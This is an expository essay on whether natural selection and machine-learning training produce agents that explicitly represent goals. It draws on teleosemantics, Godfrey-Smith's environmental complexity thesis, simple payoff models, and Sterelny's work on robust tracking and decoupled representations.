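# When selection produces agents that explicitly represent goals

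## Having a function and representing a goal

Many things behave as if they had goals. A bacterium swims toward sugar, a rat returns to a place where it once found water, and a trained computer program steers a simulated robot to a door. Natural selection shaped the bacterium and the rat, and a similar process of selection shaped the program, through a training procedure that kept adjusting it until it did well. Their behaviour alone doesn't show what goes on inside them. Some systems run on mechanisms that persist because they worked, without anything inside that stands for the result they bring about. Others contain an inner state that stands for an outcome, such as having water, and use it to work out what to do. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about when selection favours systems that represent their goals in this way. Much of the debate goes back to what Godfrey-Smith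 (1996), in *Naturalism and teleology*, called the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that cognition has the function of enabling an agent to deal with a complex environment.

### Selection in nature and in training

Selection here means any process that keeps or strengthens variants according to how well they perform. In natural selection, the variants are organisms in a population. Organisms whose traits suit their conditions leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit some of those traits, so the inherited traits spread.

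A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers usually start with random weights. They give the network an example and measure how far its output is from the desired one as a single number, the loss. The training program then uses calculus to find, for all the weights at once, the direction in which a small change to each would reduce the loss. It moves the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the cycle, often millions of times. This procedure, called gradient descent, gradually changes a single network, without a population or offspring. Internal arrangements that lower the loss grow stronger while others fade. Because each step starts from the network's current weights, training tends to produce arrangements that can be reached through a series of small improvements.

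In supervised learning, each example comes with a correct answer, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from it. In reinforcement learning there is no correct answer to compare with. Instead, the network acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated room, and a reward function gives each step a number. Training changes the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the network's policy. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy that maximises expected future reward using a predictive world model, meaning information that lets the system predict the results of its actions. Many reinforcement learning systems have no such model and just learn which actions have led to reward in which situations. A system with a world model can plan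 by working out where several courses of action lead, comparing the results with a goal and acting on the comparison.

### Selected-effect functions

A gut bacterium swims straight for a second or so, tumbles into a random new direction and swims again. Receptors on its surface bind sugar, and a chemical memory of a few seconds registers whether the concentration has risen. The bacterium cannot steer, but it tumbles less often while the concentration is rising, so it drifts toward areas with more sugar. This mechanism burns energy, stirs the water slightly and brings the bacterium to food. Only the last effect explains why the mechanism still exists, because ancestors whose tumbling depended on sugar in this way ate more and divided more often. Bringing the bacterium to sugar is the mechanism's selected-effect function, the effect of a trait that explains why selection kept it. The mechanism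 can have this function even if nothing in the bacterium represents arriving at sugar.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026), philosophers usually want an account of function to separate functions from lucky uses (noses hold up glasses, but that is not why people have them) and to allow for malfunction. A historical account does both. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping explains why there are hearts. Robert Cummins proposed a rival account on which a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, whatever its history. He accepted that, on this account, a heart unable to pump lacks the function. The historical account is the one to use for a question about what selection produces. The encyclopedia reports an objection to its use in biology from a 2022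 paper by Christie and colleagues, who argue that a trait's benefit can depend on how common the trait already is, and that such cases are widespread. Okasha replies that the objection is weaker where the population settles into a stable equilibrium. Reinforcement learning has a similar complication, since changes in a policy also change the situations it then learns from.

*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2017) allows a trained network to have selected-effect functions because it doesn't require reproduction. An activity only needs to have contributed to its bearer's retention within a population while others disappeared. Applying this to a network means treating its connections or circuits as the population, which is a bit of a stretch. The account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) doesn't need a population. An outcome becomes a function of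 a system when feedback from producing it, through learning, explains why the system is now disposed to produce it. Functions with different histories can then conflict. For example, a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a function that doesn't help it survive and works against its reproduction.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin also accepts that learning, as well as selection, can give a system functions, but sees an important difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to how a system's outputs affect its later inputs, so it can produce systems that take a step now because of what that step makes possible. Supervised learning lacks this sensitivity, so Butlin reserves the word "agent" for systems trained by reinforcement. This conclusion is about agency,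 though, and a system could exploit the effects of its outputs without representing them.

### Three ways for a rat to find water

A rat that has to find water through a dry season might manage with fixed mechanisms, which link a cue or a need to behaviour without representing an outcome or its worth. Dehydration might make the rat restless and start it walking, and damp air on one side of its nose might turn it to that side. The restlessness is a drive, a state that registers a bodily need and pushes the animal toward a type of behaviour. An animal with only such mechanisms can be fairly competent if some of them switch others off. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives the example of sea slugs that eat almost anything and would eat their own eggs, except that they release a hormone during laying that inhibits feeding. The hormone suppresses feeding without any state in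 the slug marking the eggs as bad food.

Suppose instead that the rat has value signals, inner states that rank the available actions by expected worth. At a fork in its run, going left has a high value and going right a low one. Dehydration raises the values of actions that have led to drinking, and the sight of a hawk makes hiding the highest-valued action. Spurrett calls a system of such rankings preferences and insists that it can guide action without representing goals. The rat goes left because left ranks highest, and nothing in the rat needs to represent the pool at the end. Spurrett cites recordings from neurons that control eye movements. Before an animal looked at one of two targets, the level of activity for each movement varied with the reward for making it. The signal was in the motor circuit and contained no model of the scene. The line between preferences and goals is not entirely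 sharp, since Spurrett also counts as preferences states that attach values to outcomes an animal can anticipate.

A rat with a represented goal has an inner state that stands for an outcome, in this case getting water. This state can exist when no water is present, and the rat uses it to choose among actions. To work out which way to turn, the rat also needs a world model, here something like a map. Shea describes how the rat's hippocampus provides one. Place cells there fire when the rat is at particular spots, and cells for neighbouring spots activate one another. While the rat is at rest, these cells can run through sequences that correspond to routes until a sequence links its current position to a rewarded place. The rat can then take the shortest route.

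Now suppose the pool on the left dries up and the rat glimpses a new pool, once, on the right. The rat that follows damp air goes wherever the air is damp. The rat that has only values for left and right keeps going left until enough dry visits have lowered the value for left. The rat with a goal and a map can go right at the next opportunity, even though going right has never brought it a drink.

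### Water, fitness and reward

The goal in this example is water rather than descendants, even though natural selection favors organisms that leave more descendants. Spurrett notes that an organism pursues its overall goal, whether that is reproduction, survival or a mixture, through more immediate goals such as getting calories, resting and avoiding tigers, and that its brain generally does not represent the overall goal. An organism can also achieve an immediate goal without improving its chances of leaving descendants. For example, artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugar, so an animal that sought sweetness could find it in them without getting any nourishment.

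In reinforcement learning the criterion is reward, which is easier to confuse with the goal because much of the field treats the two as one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts among the field's dogmas the "reward hypothesis", the claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. Even if true, that claim is about how to describe goals, and it doesn't imply that a trained network contains a state that represents reward. The reward function normally belongs to the training program. It shapes the weights, and the finished policy can run without it. A network rewarded for reaching doors may end up representing doors, some bright rectangle that happened to mark the doors during training, or reward itself. It may also represent no outcome at all and have only values for movements. Many training methods do build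 an internal estimate of future reward, but on its own that estimate is a value signal. It would represent reward as a goal only if the system treated more reward as an outcome and used its knowledge to find ways of getting it.

### What makes a goal explicit

A goal is explicit if it can change while the system's knowledge of the world stays the same, and the system's behaviour then changes to suit the new goal without relearning. The goal need not be conscious or written as a sentence in the head. When the rat with the map stops being thirsty and becomes hungry, it uses the same map to reach grain. A rat that has only the values for left and right it learned from drinking must learn new ones to find grain.

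Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, regard this ability of goals to combine with knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Their example is a maze in which an experimenter moves the water. If a rat stops running to the old place after minimal training, that is evidence that it represents a goal. However, moving the water changes what the rat knows, but not its goal. Outcome devaluation, which makes the water worthless to the rat, comes closer to testing the criterion. A rat that adjusts its behaviour in both cases gives better evidence that its goal and its knowledge are separate parts of it.

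A goal state can be separate from the rest of a system and still be very simple. Shea describes a toy machine that runs along a line. One register, r, tracks its distance from the start, and another holds a fixed value, t. The machine computes δ = t − r and uses δ to set the speed of its wheels, so it stops where r equals t and returns there after a push. If t is changed, the machine drives to a different spot, and everything else stays the same. In a sense, then, t passes the test. But the machine's only information about the world is its own position, and it has no alternatives to choose among. How explicit a goal is seems to depend on how many different outcomes the state can represent and how much of the same knowledge can be used to pursue any of them.

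A change of behaviour also does not prove that any knowledge is shared across goals. A table that listed an action for every pair of goal and situation would also respond at once to a new goal. This is one reason researchers read and alter the activity inside trained networks as well as watching what the networks do.

### When an inner state stands for something

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) gives the usual starting point, which is that cognitive scientists posit entities inside a system that stand for other things, often outside it. Philosophers disagree about what makes an entity stand for one thing and not another. Correlation alone is not enough to settle this, since a state that correlates with water also correlates with damp air and green plants.

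Function-based accounts, known as teleosemantics, use history to explain what a state represents. When a honeybee dances in the hive, other bees fly off in a direction and over a distance that match the dance. On Ruth Millikan's account, the dance means that there is nectar at that place, because the presence of nectar there explains why such flights helped earlier bees survive and reproduce. If there is no nectar today, the dance is mistaken. Shea keeps the history and adds requirements about how the system works. It must produce some outcome robustly, from various starting points and despite disturbances, and natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival must have stabilised that outcome. Its inner states must also relate to the world in ways that explain how it succeeds, such as by correlating with conditions or matching them as a map matches a territory. A state *describes*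 a condition if success depends on the condition holding when the state occurs, and *directs* if success depends on the state bringing the condition about, as with Shea's example "get sugar". The bee's dance both describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there.

This is a fairly weak requirement for directing, and a command that moves a hand to some position meets it. Among the philosophers Shea discusses, Price requires that the state be able to reach its outcome through a range of behaviours in different circumstances, and Dickie requires that the behaviour stop once the system detects success. Shea thinks Dickie's condition is too demanding, because it would deny directive content to simple systems in which the effect of a state clearly explains success and failure. He treats comparing the goal with the result as a further layer of sophistication, along with setting priorities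 among goals and using the same state to describe at one time and direct at another. A represented goal in the sense used above is closer to Price's view. The hand command directs a movement, but it does not help the system choose among movements by representing what they would achieve.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

Abel and Ho add a distinction from linguistics between form (syntax) and meaning (semantics). Two goals, like two sentences, can differ in form but have the same meaning. In reinforcement learning, the form of a goal is a set of reward numbers. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. They propose that the goal's meaning lies in the preferences over policies that the whole set of numbers produces. Utilities work the same way. Replacing every utility u with au + b, where a is greater than zero, can change every number but leaves the preferences the same.

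Some meanings do not fit some forms. Abel and Ho review an earlier theorem, which the two of them published with five colleagues in 2021, about rewards that depend only on the agent's current situation and not on its history. It shows that such rewards cannot express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A small case makes the reason visible. An agent alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and presses a left or a right button in each. The acceptable policies are those that press the same button in both rooms, LL and RR. The value V of a policy is a weighted sum of one reward from each room, so

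V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL),

because both sides add up the same four rewards. A reward that expressed the goal would have to make LL and RR each worth more than LR and than RL, and then the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of numbers can do that. "Press the same button in both rooms" is an easy goal to state, and still this kind of reward cannot capture it, which is another reason for not reading an agent's goals off its reward.

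The form of a goal also affects what a system can do with it. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, a rat has one best route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals before planning, it finds a route that collects all three. Goals with much the same meaning can also differ in use. Someone who resolves to eat out less and someone who resolves to cook at home more will spend their evenings in roughly the same way, so an observer could not tell from their behaviour which resolution each had made. But the resolution to cook is easier to plan from, because it can begin with a single dish.

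## The view that variable environments select for flexible behaviour

Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis offers a reason why selection would favour flexible behaviour over a fixed routine. Environments vary, and an organism that changes its behaviour to match can do better than one that always does the same thing. Seth explains in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* that the plausibility of the thesis depends on what Godfrey-Smith means by function, complexity and cognition.

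He uses "function" to mean selected-effect function, so the thesis is about why cognition exists and not about everything that people and animals now do with it. He calls an environment complex if it varies, meaning that it has many different states, and says "something is simple when it is all the same". A pond where temperature, food and predators change from day to day is more complex than the bottom of a cave. The variety also has to matter to the organism. Pebbles of many colours don't make a pond more complex for an animal that has no use for pebbles.

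His use of "cognition" is looser. Seth finds one passage that lists perception, memory, decision making and internal representation of the world, another that treats cognition as a means of producing complex behaviour, and a third that considers whether it is an advanced way of keeping conditions inside the body stable. These differences matter for represented goals because, if cognition includes internal representation by definition, defending the thesis requires showing why a varied world calls for representation in particular. The thesis is much easier to defend if cognition is whatever machinery produces varied behaviour, but the argument then supports a weaker conclusion.

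Seth also stresses that the thesis treats a complex environment as necessary for cognition to evolve, but not sufficient. Barnacles are therefore no objection to the thesis, even though they live in the same varied sea as octopuses. A better counterexample would be an animal whose cognition evolved in a uniform environment.

Godfrey-Smith finds earlier versions of the idea in Herbert Spencer and John Dewey, and he prefers Dewey's. He reads Spencer as saying that the environment leaves its imprint on organisms, whereas Dewey's organisms solve problems by intervening in the world. Dewey also held that knowledge of regularities is useful only where some things are uncertain. Organisms would have nothing to find out in a perfectly uniform world and no regularities to rely on in a perfectly chaotic one.

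### When a cue is worth following

Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Adaptive plasticity*, frames this view as a comparison between two strategies. The world has several possible states, and the right response to one is the wrong response to another. The organism has only cues that correlate imperfectly with the current state. It can follow the cues or do the same thing every time.

Suppose a small fish eats plankton, which gather near the surface on 80% of days and in deep water on the other 20%. A fish that searches at the right depth gets food worth 10 units, and one that searches at the wrong depth gets nothing. A fish that always stays near the surface gets an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8 units a day.

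Another fish goes by the brightness of the water, which indicates the right depth 70% of the time on both deep and surface days. This fish gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 units. It does worse than the fish that ignores the light, even though the light carries some information, because deep days are rare. Out of 100 days, 20 are deep days, and the light correctly indicates deep water on 14 of them. It also wrongly indicates deep water on 24 of the 80 surface days. So even when the light indicates deep water, the plankton are more likely to be near the surface.

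If the light is right 95% of the time, it indicates deep water on 19 of the 20 deep days and on only 4 of the surface days. Now the fish that follows it gets 9.5 units, 1.5 more than the fish that ignores it. But following the light takes eyes and nerves, which use energy. The strategy does better only if they use less than 1.5 units a day.

More generally, let p be the probability of the commoner state, q the probability that the cue is right, b the benefit of a matching response over a mismatch, and c the cost of the machinery. If the cue is equally accurate in both states, following it does better when

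b(q − p) > c.

Selection favours flexible behaviour only if the environment varies enough. If the plankton were near the surface on 99% of days, the fish that always stays there would get 9.9 units and beat a fish with the 95% cue, even if eyes required no resources. If the plankton were at each depth half the time, staying near the surface would yield only 5 units, and the 70% cue that was useless before would be worth up to 2 units. The variation also has to make a large enough difference to how much the fish gets. If searching at the wrong depth still yielded 9 units, the advantage of the 95% cue would shrink from 1.5 units to 0.15.

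The cue must also be reliable. In the passage that Seth quotes, Godfrey-Smith requires that distant conditions affecting the organism's well-being vary, but that their relation to the conditions it can observe remain stable. Finally, the organism must be able to supply the energy the machinery uses, which can be considerable. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, note that a blowfly's retina uses 8% of its energy.

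The comparison leaves out other organisms. Bedau (1996), in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, objects that Godfrey-Smith's model treats the environment as fixed and each organism as if it faced that environment alone. Bedau describes a simulated world where agents can only move and eat, the food never runs out and two agents cannot occupy the same spot. Even there, an agent that moves changes which spots are open to its neighbours, and their moves then change its options. In the same way, if every fish learned to go deep on the right days, they would crowd one another, and a deep day would no longer be worth 10 units. This doesn't remove the advantage of following cues, but it makes the payoffs depend on how many others follow them.

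### Tolerating change instead of tracking it

The fish that ignores the light behaves as if the more common state always holds. Turner and colleagues consider another strategy that doesn't use information, in which an animal is always ready for the most important state and does worse in the others. For example, an animal that is always poisonous doesn't need to know whether a predator is near, but it has to keep making the poison when there are no predators. They use a model to work out when an animal that uses cues could spread through a population with this strategy.

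Their main example is a jellyfish that swims away from predators. It feels touches that are stronger on average when a predator is present, but the two ranges overlap, so some errors are unavoidable. It flees when a touch is stronger than its threshold. Two traits evolve together, the threshold and the quality of the sensor, and a better sensor costs more energy. The rival is a jellyfish without touch receptors that always swims briskly. Selection favours the jellyfish with the sensor when

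γ(1 − f) − m > C.

Here m is the share of predators the jellyfish misses, and f is the share of safe occasions on which it flees. C is what it loses by having the sensor, as a fraction of what it would lose by missing every predator. The model's measure of complexity, γ, is what the jellyfish would lose by fleeing on every safe occasion, divided by what it would lose by missing every predator. When γ is close to 1, both errors do about equal harm, and doing different things at different times has a large benefit. When γ is close to 0, one error does far more harm than the other, and Turner and colleagues call the environment regular. The fish's world is fairly regular on this measure, since the fish loses 2 units a day by searching at the wrong depth over the deep days and 8 over the surface days, which makes γ 0.25.

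This is not quite complexity in Godfrey-Smith's sense, because an environment could have a hundred states and still be regular if a single response protected the animal in every state where an error would be serious.

The threshold turns out to matter as much as the sensor. In one set of values from the paper, predators are near 25% of the time. Escaping from one is worth 40 and failing to escape is worth 0. When no predator is near, staying put is worth 7 and fleeing 0.33. Suppose that two jellyfish have the same rather poor sensor, at a cost of 1.2, but that one of them flees at weaker touches than the other. The model's equations then give these results:

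| Strategy | Predators missed | Safe occasions on which it flees | Errors overall | Average payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor, always flees | 0% | 100% | 75% | 10.25 |
| Sensor, balanced threshold | 27% | 27% | 27% | 9.94 |
| Sensor, low threshold | 12% | 50% | 40% | 10.40 |

The jellyfish with the balanced threshold makes the fewest errors but does worst, because too many of its errors are fatal. The jumpy one wastes energy half the times when it is safe, but it misses few predators and can invade. Turner and colleagues think this matters for the origin of cue use, because the first sensors to arise by mutation were probably unreliable, and a suitable bias can make up for a poor sensor. As the environment becomes more regular, fewer combinations of sensor and threshold work, but moderate regularity doesn't prevent cue use from evolving.

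Regularity can even promote better sensors once animals have some. In the model, investment in the sensor rises with the combined harm from both errors, while bias depends on the difference in harm between them. Turner and colleagues consider a case where predators become deadlier, which lowers γ from 0.86 to 0.43. Populations with good enough sensors evolve better ones, because missing a predator now does more harm. In populations with poorer sensors, jellyfish that ignore information take over again. The same environmental change can therefore have opposite effects on two lineages, depending on what they had already evolved, which we would miss if we inferred an animal's cognitive needs from its present habitat.

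The model leaves out learning and assumes that genes fix both traits. It also defines cognition broadly, as any acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing of information, so a touch receptor connected to a swimming muscle counts as cognition. A later commentary, *Complex brains allow functioning in a complex environment by using information* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2025), concludes more broadly that complex environments select for complex brains, if one also considers how reliable the information is. The animals in the 2024 model have only a sensor and a threshold, so the model supports a claim about using cues better than it supports one about brains.

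### Evidence from flies, bacteria, lizards and finches

The condition on reliable cues has the best experimental support. Animals learn some associations far more easily than others. The review *Origins of Knowledge* describes, for example, how rats readily connect a taste with sickness and a sight or sound with an electric shock. Biologists call such biases prepared learning, and have long suspected that they reflect which associations were reliable in a species' past. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, tested this by exposing populations of fruit flies to different conditions for dozens of generations, pairing an unpleasant taste with a colour or with an odour. According to an account by Dunlap's university, UMSL, the key variable in their mathematical model was the statistical reliability of the association between stimulus, action and consequence.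 The flies evolved prepared learning in response to associations that had been reliable for their lineage, which supported the biologists' suspicion.

This experiment is strong because the researchers set the environments themselves. When biologists compare wild species, a difference in learning could come from diet, body size, ancestry or many other things besides the reliability of cues. Dunlap's laboratory describes its broader programme in *Experimental evolution of cognition*. The programme treats change and reliability as separate influences and examines their effects on inborn preferences as well as on learning. An inborn preference is the fly's equivalent of always staying near the surface. The laboratory lost its evolved populations when it closed during the pandemic, so nobody can run new experiments on them.

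*The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles* (2025) measured how seed beetles benefit from reliable cues within a lifetime. Female beetles had to find a patch of uninfested seeds for their eggs, five times in a row. Some received a reliable cue to its location, some an unreliable one and some none. The females with the reliable cue found the patch faster, improved more from one run to the next and laid more eggs. Because the number of eggs laid is closely tied to reproductive success, the experiment comes close to measuring the evolutionary benefit directly. It shows that information is useful when it is reliable, but not that beetles evolved their ability to learn for that reason.

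Lyon (2017), in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, looks for support in bacteria. Bacteria use signalling proteins to pass information about outside conditions into the cell. Microbiologists already take a large number of these proteins in a genome as a sign that the species lives in complex conditions, which is roughly what the thesis predicts. Lyon warns that the number of proteins is not always a good guide to how complex a bacterium's behaviour is, and proposes combining it with information about the ecological niche to find species worth studying. If researchers infer that a habitat is complex because its bacteria have many signalling proteins, they cannot then count the match between the two as evidence for the thesis, so they need an independent measure of the habitat's complexity.

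Evidence from lizards seems to count against this view. Ashton and Baeckens (2023), in *Digest*, summarise a 2022 comparison by De Meester and colleagues, which found that lizard species from environments that fluctuate over time did worse on tasks associated with behavioural flexibility than species from more stable climates. Ashton and Baeckens conclude that unpredictable environments can hamper the evolution of cognitive ability.

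A comparison of birds had the opposite result. Tebbich and Teschke (2014), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, tested woodpecker finches from a dry area where the food supply varies and from a cloud forest where it is stable. Their tests included reactions to new things and reversal learning, in which the rewarded option changes and the bird has to change its choice. The finches from the dry area were more flexible, although they were no better at a problem-solving task. All the birds belonged to one species, so part of the difference could come from individual experience rather than inheritance.

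The payoff comparison is consistent with both results. If a lizard's habitat fluctuates in ways that no cue predicts, or if food is so short in bad seasons that brain tissue uses too much energy, then fluctuation won't favour flexibility. This makes the thesis rather hard to test, because any species that is flexible in a variable habitat counts as support, and any species that isn't can be explained by poor cues or high energy use. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how reliable the cues in each habitat are separately from how much it fluctuates. Dunlap and Stephens could do that because they controlled both, but it is much harder in the wild.

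### Coordinating a body before tracking a world

The discussion so far has assumed an animal that already has senses and a way of acting, and has considered only whether to connect them. Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, object that this takes too much for granted. Single cells have dealt with their surroundings for billions of years, but on a very small scale. An animal can deal with objects much larger than a cell only because millions of its cells act together. Keijzer and Arnellos argue that the origin of this ability has more to do with the body's complexity than with the environment's.

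Keijzer and Arnellos start their argument from muscle. A small animal can swim by beating the tiny hairs on its cells, which is relatively easy to control, but contraction is harder. To squirt water from a balloon-shaped body, the animal has to tighten a large part of the body and control the opening at the same time. This takes fast signals across a whole sheet of cells, and they suggest that the first nervous systems provided these signals. They point out that nerves and muscles always occur together in living animals.

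Sensing could have grown out of this coordination. In a sheet of connected cells, a contraction in one place pulls on cells elsewhere, and cells respond to being pulled. The animal's own movements therefore produce patterns of tension across its body, which change when it bumps into something. In the earlier *Moving and sensing without input and output* (2015), Keijzer imagines an idealised animal that could register shapes and textures in this way without separate sense organs. On this view, as Miłkowski summarises it in *Is Empiricism Empirically False?* (2017), the nervous system first evolved for action and not for receiving sensory input.

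Sponges and jellyfish show what difference coordination makes. Sponges can contract to expel dirt, but they have no nerve cells, and a signal may take between half an hour and an hour to cross the body. They feed by filtering bacteria from the water. Jellyfish have nerves and muscles, and they can swim, escape and handle food quickly. Keijzer and Arnellos think that feeding on large items may have driven the change to a body with nerves and muscles. Such an animal must position its body, take in the food and digest it in a gut. But the food could be plentiful and lie still, in which case the environment might be quite uniform and all the difficulty would be in coordinating the body.

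They admit that their account is preliminary and that a defender of the thesis could try to show that eating large items involves environmental complexity after all. Godfrey-Smith concedes part of the objection in his reply, *Complexity revisited* (2017). He still sees value in the thesis but thinks he was wrong to place it on the side of externalism, the attempt to explain what is inside organisms by what is outside them. He had already moved in this direction in an interview that Marshall published as *Philosophy of biology*, where he said the role of environmental complexity is better understood in terms of feedback and reciprocal influence. An organism's traits and past actions affect which parts of the world matter to it, and those parts in turn affect how it evolves.

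Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, takes seriously the idea that early animals led self-contained lives. Genetic evidence suggests that animals already had nervous systems by the Ediacaran period, about 635 to 540 million years ago, yet the known fossils from that period show no legs, claws or sophisticated eyes. He also considers classical conditioning as evidence on the other side. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. This way of dealing with patterns in the outside world is extremely widespread today. If it evolved only once in the large group of animals that have a left and a right side, it may be 600 million years old, and Ediacaran animals were paying more attention to their surroundings than their fossils suggest. It could also have evolved several times, so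 this evidence is inconclusive.

The objection is strongest against the thesis as an account of how nervous systems began. A mechanism that first spread because it coordinated muscles could later have become more complex because it tracked food and predators, and the thesis could still be right about that later stage. The objection also bears on goals, because it shows that a lot of internal machinery can evolve without much variety in the environment. That machinery need not represent any outcome, since coordinating a squirt of water requires only that the right cells contract at the right time.

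### What a reflex can do

The fish that follows the light earns 9.5 units whether or not it represents plankton. It could have two reflexes, one that sends it down when the water looks one way and one that sends it up when it looks the other. The reflexes are fixed, though the behaviour they produce is flexible. The payoff comparison counts only what the fish does and the resources its machinery uses. If a fish with a represented goal went to the same depths on the same days but its brain used more resources, the fish with the reflexes would have the higher payoff.

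Godfrey-Smith wanted to explain why the basic mental tool kit exists, and his thesis doesn't depend on any particular theory of how it works, as a review of his 1996 book in Times Higher Education noted. So nobody can infer representation from environmental complexity alone. Seth criticises the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro for making this kind of inference, that a sufficiently complex environment requires a psychological mechanism because a merely physiological one could not cope.

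Complicated behaviour is no better as evidence. Seth recalls Herbert Simon's imaginary ant, which crosses a beach by turning right when a lump of sand is on its left and left when one is on its right. Its path looks intricate because the beach is bumpy, but the rule is simple. Seth also describes simulated agents with seven distance sensors, which Randall Beer evolved to centre themselves under falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agents behaved as if they classified shapes. Beer had to analyse their networks to trace their accurate responses to a subtle interplay between sensory input and internal state.

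Learning makes behaviour more flexible still, but an animal can learn without representing goals. Experiments have shown classical conditioning in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A conditioned animal can learn to link a new cue to a response without representing what the response is for. Godfrey-Smith discusses a series of creatures that Daniel Dennett proposed, each able to adapt in a further way. Some adapt only through natural selection over generations. "Skinnerian" creatures can also learn by trial and error, repeating actions that had good results. "Popperian" creatures can try out an action internally and discard it before it does any harm. Only the Popperian creatures clearly resemble the rat that plans a route to water, but a variable world with reliable cues could favour any of these abilities.

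Adding more states to the world doesn't change this by itself. An animal that faces a hundred important situations, each with its own reliable cue, could manage with a hundred reflexes. Schulz's criticism of the thesis depends on how the resources needed for so many reflexes compare with those needed to represent goals. Sterelny extends the thesis to environments where no single cue is reliable enough for a reflex to work.

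## The view that ambiguous environments and many options select for decoupled representations

Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, which Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, describes as a hardwired response to the oleic acid that corpses give off as they decay. The ant doesn't need to recognise a corpse, so a live ant daubed with oleic acid would presumably be carried out too. Kim Sterelny calls this kind of mechanism a detection system, because it ties one cue to one response. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, reconstructs Sterelny's account in detail and gives another of his examples, the cockroach, which runs from gusts of air like the one a striking toad makes. Spurrett doubts that any animal has a perfectly pure detection system, but thinks the idea is useful as a simple starting case. Such systems use little energy and work well as long as the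 cue is reliable.

### When cues mislead

Sterelny calls an environment transparent if the cues an animal can detect correspond simply and reliably to the things that matter to it. An ants' nest is transparent if only corpses smell of oleic acid. An environment is translucent if the correspondence is complicated. A snake in the grass may rustle, smell or do neither, and the wind rustles the grass too, so an animal that relied on rustling would often flee when there was no snake and sometimes fail to flee when there was one.

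Other organisms can make an animal's environment more ambiguous because they profit from its mistakes. Some fireflies find mates by approaching a particular sequence of flashes, and predators produce the same sequence to lure them. Parasitic beetles live in ants' nests by imitating the ants' chemical signals and begging gestures. Sterelny calls environments like these hostile. The publisher's description of Sterelny (2003), *Thought in a hostile world*, gives the book's central idea as "thought is a response to threat", since enemies lie and hide as well as doing physical harm.

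Roboticists and philosophers, among them Rodney Brooks and Andy Clark, had argued that intelligent behaviour usually doesn't require a model of the world. Sterelny (2001) replies in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays* that most of their examples involve inanimate things and so leave out hostility. A parasite's egg can become harder to recognise because animals have become good at recognising it, whereas a rock doesn't. He considers competition and predation the main reason selection took some animals from simple detection to representing the world.

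Deception has limits, however. Browne points out that an edible moth can protect itself by copying a toxic moth's colours only if toxic moths with those colours exist. As edible mimics become more common, predators have less reason to avoid the colours. Deception therefore tends to make cues less reliable but not worthless, and an animal can still use an unreliable cue by combining it with others.

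### The reed warbler and the cuckoo's egg

Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers. A warbler that keeps the cuckoo's egg raises the wrong chick, and one that throws out its own egg loses a chick. According to Sterelny, warblers decide whether to reject an egg based on its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. He calls this robust tracking, which means following one feature of the world through several cues.

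A made-up example shows why extra cues help. Suppose that 10 nests in 100 contain a cuckoo's egg. There is a suspiciously coloured egg in 80% of those nests, but also in 10% of the others, because warblers' own eggs vary. That makes 8 nests where the suspicious egg is a cuckoo's and 9 where it is the warbler's own. A warbler that rejected eggs by colour alone would be wrong more often than right.

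Suppose that warblers see a cuckoo near 60% of the nests with a cuckoo's egg and 10% of the others, whatever the colour of the eggs. Both signs then occur in 4.8 of the nests with a cuckoo's egg (60% of 8) and 0.9 of the others (10% of 9). If a warbler rejected an egg only when it saw both signs, 84% of its rejections would be correct. But it would also keep more than half of the cuckoos' eggs. Like the jellyfish with a poor sensor, it would need a threshold that suited the harm from each error.

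Using several cues also makes an animal harder to fool. If cuckoos evolve eggs that match the warblers' in colour, a warbler that uses only colour can't tell them apart, but one that has also seen the cuckoo still has some evidence that an egg is foreign. Browne describes this as compensating for damage or subversion in one channel by relying on the others.

For Sterelny, hostile environments produce robust tracking only if suitable variation is available and, as with the fish looking for plankton, the better decisions are worth more than the extra machinery.

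Robust tracking doesn't by itself produce a belief-like state. The warbler's cues could all feed into a mechanism that only rejects eggs, and its response would still be fixed, however good the evidence.

### Many responses to one feature

A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert, depending on the circumstances. Sterelny calls this response breadth. He says an animal that combines it with robust tracking has a decoupled representation, which tracks a feature of the world and can inform many behaviours without being tied to any one of them. He regards such states as belief-like. The blog post *Decoupled Representation* (2005) quotes him calling true beliefs a "fuel for success" because they are useful in many different actions.

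The same post explains why Sterelny expects robust tracking and response breadth to evolve together. One cue could in principle produce a decoupled state, but he thinks a single cue would usually be too unreliable. If ten behaviours depend on one state, an error in that state can spoil all ten, and an improvement in tracking benefits them all.

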